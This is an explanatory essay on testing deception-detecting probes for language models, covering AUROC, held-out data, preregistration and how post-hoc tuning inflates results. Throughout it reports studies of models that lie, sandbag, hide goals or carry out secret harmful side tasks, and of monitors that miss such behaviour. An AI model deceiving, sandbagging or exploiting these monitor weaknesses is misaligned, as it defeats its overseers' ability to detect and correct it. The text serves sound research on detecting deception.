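# When a detection hypothesis fails on held-out data: new declared experiments versus post-hoc testing

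## Detectors, held-out data and declared predictions

A detection hypothesis is a claim that a specific signal, computed in a specified way, separates cases where a behaviour occurs from cases where it does not. In AI safety research the behaviour is often deception: a language model states something false, or leaves out something it did, in text that looks ordinary. Because the text may not reveal the deception, researchers look for a signal elsewhere, most often in the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. They build a detector on one set of cases, predict how well it will do on a second, held-out set, and then test it. If the prediction fails, what the researchers do next largely determines whether a later success is credible.

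### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on these activations.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out the steps for building a detector in a post on "defection probes", which its researchers built to predict when a deliberately corrupted model would switch to harmful behaviour. To apply the same method to deception, a researcher starts with texts labelled deceptive or honest, runs each one through the model and stores the activations at one chosen layer. A text of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors, which the researcher has to reduce to one, for instance by averaging them (Anthropic keeps only the last). The researcher then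 averages the vectors of all the deceptive texts and subtracts the average of the honest ones. The result is a direction in activation space that points from honest to deceptive. To score a new text, the researcher projects its vector onto that direction.

If each text's activations are two numbers, and the deceptive texts average (3, 1) and the honest texts (1, 2), subtracting the averages gives the direction (2, −1). A new text with activations (2, 1) scores 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, between the average honest text's score of 0 and the average deceptive text's score of 5. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write the general form as θᵀAgg(A), where A is the table of activations with one row per token, Agg is the rule that pools the rows into a single vector, and θ is the direction. They tried four pooling rules: the mean, the maximum,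 the last token and a weighted average. Instead of subtracting averages, many researchers find θ by logistic regression, which searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples.

The detector is this entire procedure: the signal, layer, pooling, direction and, if it has to raise an alarm, threshold. A researcher who switches from mean to maximum pooling has built a different detector, even if both are called "the deception probe".

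A detection hypothesis is incomplete until the researcher has fixed what counts as a positive case. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and collected 1,000 answers of each kind. Between 29 and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes separated these answers from the honest ones as well as they separated the real lies, so they may have detected the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper on how to label such cases, also questions whether a model that plays a deceptive character is engaged in strategic deception at all.

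### Ranking and alarms

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a deceptive text with an honest one. The 0.9 is higher than all three honest scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The deceptive text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

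A working monitor needs a threshold to decide which cases to stop or send to a human, but AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that do. The toy data give a respectable AUROC of 0.78, but an operator who tolerates no false alarms must set the threshold above 0.7, and then the monitor flags only one of the three deceptive texts.

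Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported both kinds of figure in 2025 for probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, and at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. A high AUROC does not always come with such a high detection rate. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of AI agents that misreport their own work, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for false claims that reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it flagged 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 5%, it flagged all of them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 flagged none of 38 positive cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Gao labels that test as having insufficient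 support because the plan had called for at least 40 positives.

Repeated checks also increase false alarms. Gao points out that if a monitor checks a harmless task ten times and the checks are independent, a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes about 40% per task. When attacks are rare, a larger share of alerts are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. For example, if 20 of 1,000 cases are attacks, a threshold that flags 16 of them and a fifth of the 980 harmless cases produces 196 false alerts, or about 12 for every true one.

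The AUROC is still a suitable measure for a first test. Whether a signal exists at all is a question about ranking, and the AUROC measures ranking by comparing every positive case with every negative one. Gao accepts ranking on held-out data as evidence that a probe can extract the information from the activations, but requires much more evidence before calling the probe a valid alarm.

### Which cases can test a detector

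A flexible enough procedure will separate almost any small set of examples, sometimes by relying on accidents of wording that never recur. Machine-learning researchers guard against this by dividing their data. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe the standard arrangement in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. The researcher fits the model, here the direction θ, on the training set. They then compare the fitted candidates, say one probe per layer, on the validation set and pick the best. Finally, they measure the winner once, on the test set. Kumar's 2,000 examples divide into 1,200 for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing. The training and validation sets together are the development data, which the researcher may use freely. The test set is the held-out data, as long as it has played no part in building or choosing the detector.

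A validation score can mislead even though the detector's direction was not fitted on the validation cases, because the score depends partly on luck. Suppose a detector's true AUROC, over an endless supply of cases, is 0.60. On a particular hundred cases, the measured value may be 0.55 or 0.66, since some samples happen to suit the detector better than others. If the researcher fixed the detector before looking at those cases, the luck averages out over repeated samples. A researcher who compares twenty detectors on the same hundred cases and keeps the best has selected partly for luck, so the winning score is on average too high. The same hundred cases therefore give an unbiased estimate for a detector fixed beforehand, but a biased one if the researcher adjusted the detector after seeing its results on them.

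Hofman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts depression in teenagers, finds a disappointing accuracy on the test set, changes the model to reduce overfitting and tests it again on the same cases. The second accuracy is not an unbiased estimate, even if the change was sensible.

Holding out data can also fail in less obvious ways. If the honest answer to a question is in the training set and the deceptive answer is in the test set, or vice versa, the two sets are not independent, which may raise the score. Even a clean split only estimates performance on more cases from the same source, and probes can do much worse on new kinds of data. There may also be too few positive examples to split into training, validation and test sets. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained some probes on fewer than ten positive examples, used no validation set for their main results. They fixed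 their probes' settings instead, so tuning could not inflate the scores.

### How much could be chance

To judge whether the six-case example's AUROC of 0.78 could be due to chance, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. For a detector, the null hypothesis is that the scores carry no information about the labels, so the true AUROC is 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. There are 20 ways to pick which three of the six scores belong to the deceptive texts, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Four of them put seven or more pairs in the right order, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.20. A perfect ranking of the six cases would give a p-value of 1/20, the lowest possible with three deceptive texts.

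A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.20 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put that misreading first in their list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also stress the calculation's other assumptions, including that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. The count of 4 in 20 is correct for one detector tested once, but it would be wrong if the researcher had tried five detectors on those six texts and shown only the best.

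By the same reasoning, a 95% confidence interval contains every possible true AUROC that gives a p-value above 0.05 when tested against the data. When the method is validly applied, 95% of such intervals, on average, contain the true value. The usual approximation is crude with as few cases as the toy detector has, but it gives an interval from about 0.37 to the maximum of 1, which rules out very little.

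Beating chance is a low standard. With thousands of cases, an AUROC of 0.53 can have a tiny p-value and still be useless. A researcher who expects a signal of a certain strength therefore does better to set a pass bar in advance, which is the number a result must reach to count as support.

### Exploring, confirming and putting it on record

Exploratory research looks for patterns, while confirmatory research tests a pattern already specified. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) describe this as the difference between generating hypotheses from existing observations and testing them on new ones, and complain that scientists accept the distinction in principle but ignore it in practice. Both kinds of research are valuable. Nobody knows beforehand which layer of a model carries a signal, so it is reasonable to try them all. *Preregistering NLP Research*,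 a 2021 paper on language-processing research, exempts such exploratory work from preregistration on the understanding that it produces hypotheses for a later confirmatory study.

Pre-registration is a dated, unalterable record of the hypothesis, data, analysis and criterion for success, made before the results are seen. The practice began in medicine. The United States Congress passed a law requiring the registration of clinical trials in 1997, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, according to the official timeline *History, Policies, and Laws*. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors said its member journals would consider a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient, according to the National Library of Medicine. The editors wanted to stop researchers from publishing some results and withholding others. Psychology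 adopted the practice after several famous findings failed to replicate. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, date some of the first records on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, to 2012, though a parapsychology journal ran a forerunner from 1976 to 1992. A typical record contains the hypotheses, sampling plan, rules for excluding data, outcome measures and statistical analysis. For experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, would add the exact model version, the full prompts and a history of the pilot tests.

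*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid inference does not require pre-registration, and on that narrow point it seems right. If a researcher fixes a detector before testing it, the estimate is just as good without pre-registration. But a reader of the paper cannot know whether the detector was fixed first, and the researcher's own memory of the plan is weak evidence. A registration record lets other people check the order of events.

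### An invented case

In a made-up example, a researcher studies a model with 1,024 attention heads. An attention head is a small component within a layer that moves information from one token to another, and a probe can read its output vector like any other activation. Real models can have a number of heads of about this size. The largest Gemma 3 model that Kumar studied, with 27 billion parameters, has 1,984 heads, 32 in each of its 62 layers.

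The researcher computes a score from every head on the development data, and one head stands out with an AUROC of 0.85. This work is exploratory. The researcher then declares a prediction that this head, with its layer, pooling and direction unchanged, will reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on 50 deceptive and 50 honest cases not used so far. This threshold is well below 0.85, which allows for some decline.

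The result is 0.58. Fifty deceptive and fifty honest cases make 2,500 pairs, and the head put 1,450 of them in the right order. Chance would give about 1,250, and the prediction required at least 1,750.

The researcher now has the 100 cases on disk, with their labels and activations, and several ideas about why the detector failed. Averaging over tokens may have diluted a signal that taking the maximum would reveal. A neighboring head may carry the signal instead, or a few of the honest cases may be mislabeled. Each idea takes minutes to try on the same 100 cases, and one of them may well bring the AUROC above 0.70. The researcher could instead pick one idea, write it down as a new prediction with its own pass bar, and collect new cases, whose contents and results nobody choosing the hypothesis has seen. That may take weeks, and the new prediction may also fail.

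## What a failed held-out test shows

The attention head's AUROC of 0.58 fell short of the declared 0.70, so the prediction failed. It is still unclear how well the head works and why it did so much worse on the held-out data than on the development data.

### Sampling error

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error, the typical amount by which an AUROC varies from one sample of cases to another:

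SE = √{[W(1 − W) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − W²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − W²)] / mn}

W is the AUROC, and m and n are the numbers of deceptive and honest cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random deceptive cases both score above one random honest case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random deceptive case scores above two random honest ones. The formula includes both because the 2,500 pairs in the example are not independent. A single honest text with a very high score can put up to 50 pairs in the wrong order. The exact values of Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the distribution hardly affects the standard error. They therefore use the approximations Q₁ = W/(2 − W) and Q₂ = 2W²/(1 + W).

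With W = 0.58, Q₁ is about 0.408 and Q₂ about 0.426. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.244, 3.530 and 4.382, which add up to 8.156. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.057. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.58, from about 0.47 to 0.69.

The declared 0.70 lies just outside this interval. A head with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.58 or lower only about 1% of the time. But the interval includes both chance and 0.65, which would be a weak but real signal. The researcher can therefore drop the claim of 0.70 but can't conclude that the head carries no information about deception. If the development score of 0.85 were the head's true AUROC on these cases, 0.58 would be almost seven standard errors too low, so an unlucky held-out sample can't explain the whole drop.

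A weak signal was also unlikely to pass the test. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.65, the standard error with 50 cases per class is 0.055, and the detector scores 0.70 or higher only about 18% of the time. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 passes half the time, and one at 0.75 passes about 85% of the time. Hanley and McNeil warn that when a small study finds no significant difference, there is a real possibility that it missed one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. With 200 per class, a result of 0.58 would have an interval of about 0.52 to 0.64, excluding both chance and 0.65.

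All these figures assume independent cases. If the 50 deceptive texts were variations on five prompts, the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

### Same source or new kind of case

What a failure means depends on where the held-out cases came from. If the researcher shuffled one collection of texts and set 100 aside, the development and held-out cases share the same topics, prompts and labelling method. A detector that works on one set should then work on the other, so a failure counts against it. But if the development data were role-played lies and the held-out cases came from coding agents that hid their mistakes, the detector may still work on role-played lies, in which case the failure only narrows its scope.

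The gap between the two kinds of test can be large. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models in 12 settings that encourage lying. In one, a chess model learns that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?", training the whole detector model rather than a probe on its activations. They used half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing.

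On the lie types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without that training. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Some detectors transferred to similar-looking settings. One trained on models that falsely denied an ability with ASCII text also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting.

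EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, reported worse failures in a 2026 post about Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest with a public leaderboard. Its researchers built more than ten linear probes, mostly by subtracting average activations. Probes often did well on the development data but dropped to chance or below on the contest's held-out data. After the contest, the researchers ran five unchanged probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly below chance on at least one, where deceptive texts tended to get lower scores than honest ones.

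A score well below chance differs from a score near 0.5 because the detector still separates the two groups, but in the wrong order. EleutherAI suggests that the probes pick up real signals associated with lying in particular settings, and that the role of these signals changes with context.

### Seven explanations

There are at least seven possible explanations for the head's drop from 0.85 to 0.58, and several may be true at once. Each predicts something different about data the researcher doesn't have yet.

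The standard error shows that bad luck in the held-out sample can explain only part of the fall. If the head's true AUROC is 0.65, its score should rise towards 0.65 when the researcher runs the unchanged detector on several hundred more cases from the held-out source. If it stays near 0.58 with a much narrower interval, chance is no longer a good explanation.

A coding error is the easiest explanation to check. The researcher may have read the wrong head's output, pooled the wrong tokens or swapped some labels. Running the held-out code on the development cases should reproduce the 0.85 exactly. If it doesn't, the two runs used different detectors. An error shared by both runs would pass this check, so a second person should also rewrite the code from the description. Cooney, Africa and Irving did this for Apollo Research's deception probes in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy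 in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses flagged at a 1% false-positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. People are more likely to look for bugs after a disappointing result, so errors like this one, which make a detector look better than it is, can survive longer. A threshold error could not explain the example's 0.58, because that figure is an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

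The researcher chose the head because it scored best of 1,024 on the development data, so its 0.85 was probably partly luck, which is a form of overfitting. If overfitting explains the failure, the head should also score well below 0.85 on new cases from the same source. If it still scores 0.85 there, overfitting is not the problem, and the held-out cases must differ from the development data in some way.

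That difference could be a shortcut. If most of the deceptive texts in the development data were about finance and most of the honest ones about cooking, a head that responds to finance would look like a deception detector. It would still perform well on new cases from the same source, but not on data where topic and deception are unrelated. To test for this, researchers can collect honest texts about finance and deceptive texts about cooking. A head that relies on the shortcut will score the honest finance texts higher. The same method can test for shortcuts based on answer length or format.

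Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe can fail on held-out data because it learned a shortcut. In his game, a model is given a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either. For a Gemma 2 model that lied on every rival trial, a probe trained on ally trials to detect the true bit scored 0.006 on the rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. This is an easy case, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and the prompt stated the bit outright, but it still shows that a score far below chance doesn't mean the information is gone.

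The labels may be wrong instead. If a share f of the labels in each class is wrong at random, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f. Errors in a quarter of the held-out labels would therefore lower a true 0.85 to about 0.68, and lowering it to 0.58 would require errors in about 39%. Such rates are possible. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. Among cases in which a model defended its own earlier output, 46% changed. Some responses had originally been labeled lies because the model switched to the user's opinion, although models sometimes switch answers at random.

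Labels can also be wrong in a more basic way, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. To test whether labels caused the failure, people who can't see the head's scores should relabel all 100 cases, including the ones it ranked correctly. If wrong labels caused the failure, the unchanged head's AUROC will rise.

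Another possible explanation is that the signal exists for only one kind of deception. When every kind is compared with the same honest cases, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of deceptive cases. If the head still reached 0.85 on 11 of the 50 deceptive cases and was at chance on the other 39, its overall AUROC would be 0.58. If this explanation is right, the head should score high on new cases of one kind and near 0.5 on the rest.

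Detectors often perform differently on different kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained a standard probe on a model told to pretend to be honest or deceptive. The probe scored 0.984 on a dataset of explicitly prompted lies, but 0.374 on one where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. A good overall score can hide the same problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses were spontaneous; the rest were instructed. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous ones.

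Finally, the hypothesis may be false. In that case, the head has no useful information about deception, and its score should stay near 0.5 on every new dataset once the code and labels are correct and the shortcuts are gone. This explanation is the hardest to establish because the researcher has to rule out the others first. Even if this head has no useful information about deception, other parts of the model might. To check, a researcher can train a new probe on some of the new cases and test it on others.

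In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) made this comparison on a Llama model. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those two datasets scored 0.936 and 0.869 on them. The activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for reading it. However, a newly trained probe can also learn shortcuts, so its high score is only evidence that something in the activations separates the two groups.

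### Probes that did transfer

Probes can detect kinds of deception they were not trained on. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Most were artificial conversations in which a model answers a question about its own earlier statements. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had received secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, slightly better in both cases than the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

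Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues had found balanced accuracies on such models of 0.52 and 0.50 for two earlier detectors, one of them a probe, and 0.65 for their own new probe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

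Part of this gap may come from the measures, since balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. In EleutherAI's post, one of the contest's baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.854 on a set of lies by a Qwen model and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained on far more varied data than most earlier work, and their results on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full 153,000 training rows. They used equal numbers of true and false transcripts and controlled for length and number of messages so that the probe couldn't use either as a shortcut. They included only falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, and they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. When testing, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No"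 to cancel out any bias from the rest of the conversation.

Their more complex probes, which read several layers and many tokens, seem to have mattered less. On most of the larger models, the simple linear probe scored within 0.05 of the others. The exception was Kimi K3, where it scored 0.89 and the two most complex probes scored 0.98. The size of the tested model made a clearer difference, since every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. The attention head in the example, chosen from one development set, had almost none of these advantages.

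Yoo and Skapars improved transfer without adding any training data. They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing data varied most, and looked for a subset that would transfer. When they used labels from the new datasets to choose the components, the AUROC rose by 0.22 for insider trading reports and 0.23 for sandbagging. They call this an upper bound, because the choice depended on data of the kind they were testing. They also had a language model choose components from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent. This is the fairer test of transfer because it used none of the new data. On these two hard datasets, it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging.

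### Narrowing the claim

After a failure, the most tempting explanation is often that the signal exists for only one kind of deception, because this saves part of the original claim. The researcher might divide the 50 deceptive cases into five kinds, with ten in each, and find that the head reaches 0.74 on lies about money. The researcher then narrows the claim from "this head detects deception" to "this head detects financial deception".

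The new claim may be true, but the held-out data can't confirm it, because the researcher got the claim from those data. With only ten deceptive cases in a group, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10. Even if the head's true AUROC is 0.58 for all five kinds of deception, at least one group will reach 0.70 in roughly 40% of such experiments. The researcher would then report whichever kind happened to score highest. "This head reaches 0.70 on financial deception" is a new detection hypothesis and needs fresh cases of financial deception. The held-out data could have tested this claim if the researcher had named financial deception in the original declaration, with its own pass bar and enough cases.

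The same caution applies to choosing a detector to suit each kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues raised their score on the pressured lies from 0.374 to 0.697 with a probe trained on prompts about dishonesty under pressure. The similarity between those prompts and the lies plausibly explains the gain, but they chose the probe for each dataset by running all the candidates on that dataset and reporting the best score. The 0.697 is therefore a reason to test the pressure probe on fresh cases, where it may do worse.

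Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a further test on their one clear failure, the hidden-goal model on which the probe had an AUROC of 0.63. This model was trained to do badly at maths questions in English and to deny this when asked. They suspected that the model didn't really believe it had this goal when it denied it, which would make the "lie" label wrong. When they put an example of the deliberate underperformance into the conversation before asking, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the added example also meant that the denial contradicted something in the transcript, and most of the falsehoods in the probe's training data were of that kind. We would therefore also expect this result if the probe had simply missed a real lie the first time.

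## Tuning after the failure: how post-hoc changes create false success

The researcher tries to rescue the failed head with small changes, each made for a sensible reason. On the same 100 held-out cases where the head scored an AUROC of 0.58, the researcher replaces the average over tokens with the maximum, because a lie may take up only a few words, and the AUROC rises to 0.61. A weighted average gives 0.57. A head in the next layer seems to do worse, at 0.41, but the researcher then flips the sign of its direction, so that low scores count as deceptive, and gets 0.59.

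The researcher then returns to the original head and rereads the cases it ranked badly. Five honest texts with high scores now look ambiguous because they contain polite exaggerations. Each scores above 45 of the 50 deceptive texts, so each contributes only 5 correctly ordered pairs. Dropping them leaves 1,425 correct pairs out of 2,250, an AUROC of 0.63. Five deceptive texts with low scores also look doubtful, and each scores above only 4 of the 45 remaining honest texts. Without them, 1,405 of 2,025 pairs are correct, and the AUROC is 0.69. The detector hasn't changed, but the researcher has reread only the cases that hurt the score, and would probably have found similar ambiguities among the cases that helped it.

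The researcher could also look for a subgroup where the detector works, which often succeeds by luck, as the example of lies about money showed. Or they could change the metric. If they report balanced accuracy and pick the threshold that works best on these same cases, a detector with no signal will average about 0.56 instead of 0.50.

An honest plan could have included any one of these choices. The false success comes from making them after seeing which ones help.

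### How chance adds up

Suppose the head and all its variants carry no information, so every true AUROC is 0.5. With 50 deceptive and 50 honest cases, the standard error is 0.058, so a detector passes a test at the 5% level if it scores above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058, or about 0.595. A single test fixed in advance passes 5% of the time. If the researcher tries 20 independent variants, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher can also choose the sign freely, a score below 0.405 counts as a success too, and the false-positive rate of a single test doubles to 10%.

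The declared pass bar of 0.70 gives much better protection against pure noise. A useless detector reaches it about 3 times in 10,000, and at least one of 20 independent useless detectors reaches it only about 0.6% of the time. This protection is lost if the researcher abandons the bar. After a failure, they may be tempted to claim instead that a variant is "significantly better than chance", which requires only 0.595. The bar also protects less well against exaggerating a weak signal. If 20 independent variants all have a true AUROC of 0.60, each reaches 0.70 about 4% of the time, and at least one does so more than half the time.

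Real variants are rarely independent. The mean and the maximum of the same head's output tend to rise and fall together, so if one falls below the threshold, the other probably does too. Two variants that always gave identical scores would amount to a single test, with an error rate of 5%. If the scores of 20 useless variants have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, at least one beats 0.595 about 34% of the time, compared with about 14% at a correlation of 0.9. But the researcher can't assume a high correlation, because a neighbouring head, a different subgroup and a new metric may give weakly correlated results.

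### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. To show how much these decisions matter, they had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the Beatles listeners were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). Listening to a song can't change a person's age, so the effect was false even though the participants were real and the statistical methods legitimate.

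For each of several common practices, Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| Practice | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two outcome measures and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% | 1.6% |
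| Choosing whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Choosing which of three experimental conditions to report | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The tests in the first row were correlated, which lowered the false positive rate. The researcher ran one test on each of two measures, which had a correlation of 0.5, and a third on their average. These tests produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests.

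Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical blog post, objects that each practice alone raises the error rate only slightly. A researcher needs to combine several to get near 61%, and a threshold of 0.01 makes this much harder. The post recommends disregarding significant results with p-values above 0.01. This is a fair reading of the figures, and it supports a strict pass threshold. But combining practices is easier for a researcher with stored activations, who can do it in an afternoon, than for a psychologist, who has to recruit more people to add a condition. Even at 0.01, combining all the practices produces a false positive more than a fifth of the time.

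In the simulations, the researcher runs every analysis and picks a winner. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that the same problem, which they called the garden of forking paths, arises when a researcher runs only one. Suppose the researcher reads the held-out texts, notices that the deceptive passages are short, switches to maximum pooling for that reason, and computes a single new AUROC. If the deception had been spread evenly through the texts, the researcher would have kept the mean and tried another layer. The 5% error rate assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. In the extreme case, where looking at the data always leads the researcher to the better of two independent tests, the true error rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though the researcher runs only one test.

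A count of the analyses on disk is too low because it omits those the researcher would have tried if the data had looked different. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes one reported model as standing in for a larger set of counterfactual analyses that nobody ran. The set grows quickly because the choices multiply, as Vaccaro points out for experiments with AI agents. Four pooling rules, five layers, two signs, three exclusion rules, six choices of subgroup (including none) and three metrics make 2,160 possible detection tests. Nobody can reliably list such a set after the fact, so a simple correction for 20 or 50 tests will not repair the p-value.

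The next step is often HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known", a term the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined in 1998 for presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. In the example, the researcher would write a paper that explains in its introduction why financial deception should activate this head, then reports 0.74 on financial deception in its results. Readers would take this for a prediction that could have failed, and the paper would leave out the original prediction, which did fail.

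### Can evidence support the hypothesis it suggested?

Suppose two researchers apply the same detector to the same 100 cases and both get a score of 0.71. One predicted this result, and the other found the detector on the twentieth attempt. Philosophers disagree about whether the score supports the detector equally well in both cases.

John Worrall, a philosopher of science, argues that evidence used to construct a hypothesis usually can't support the general theory behind it. One example is the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's claim that God created the rocks with fossils already in them. Any fossils would fit this claim, so the fit is no reason to believe it. Worrall does allow that if someone already has good reason to accept a theory with an adjustable part, the data can support a particular setting of that part. In the deception example, the development data may support the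 statement "if any single head signals deception, this is a good candidate". They give much less support to the claim that some head signals deception, because one of the 1,024 heads would have ranked first even if none of them signalled deception.

According to Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. A single declared test at 0.595 exposes a useless detector 95% of the time. In a search through 20 independent useless variants, at least one passes 64% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence. Mayo does accept some cases where the same data both suggest a claim and support it. If a teacher averages a class's test scores, the scores both suggest the claim about the average and establish it, because the procedure could hardly have gone wrong. Similarly, the 100 cases fully support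 the statement that the head scored 0.58 on them.

The opposing view is that only the hypothesis and the data matter. John Maynard Keynes defended this view in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction imaginary, and many Bayesians agree. They measure support by comparing how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true with how probable they are if it is false, and that comparison doesn't include when someone thought of the hypothesis.

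A Bayesian can still be suspicious of the second researcher for a different reason, which is that the variant that passed may have been implausible beforehand. Suppose one in 20 variants of this sort has a true AUROC of 0.70 and the rest have no signal. A real detector beats 0.595 about 98% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. A variant that passes is then real with probability (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 51%. If earlier work had given this variant an even chance of being real, the same result would raise the probability to about 95%. A researcher who declares one detector has usually chosen a plausible one.

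This answer is coherent, but it depends on prior odds that nobody can estimate well after seeing the results. Once maximum pooling has won, the argument that lies occupy only a few words seems stronger than it did before, and the researcher would have found an equally good argument for the mean if it had won. The Bayesian view also doesn't excuse leaving out the failed variants, because they are evidence about whether the model carries any such signal. Mayo's question is more practical for detectors, because anyone with the full procedure can estimate how often it passes a useless detector, while there are no agreed prior odds for attention heads.

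### How far defensible choices can move a result

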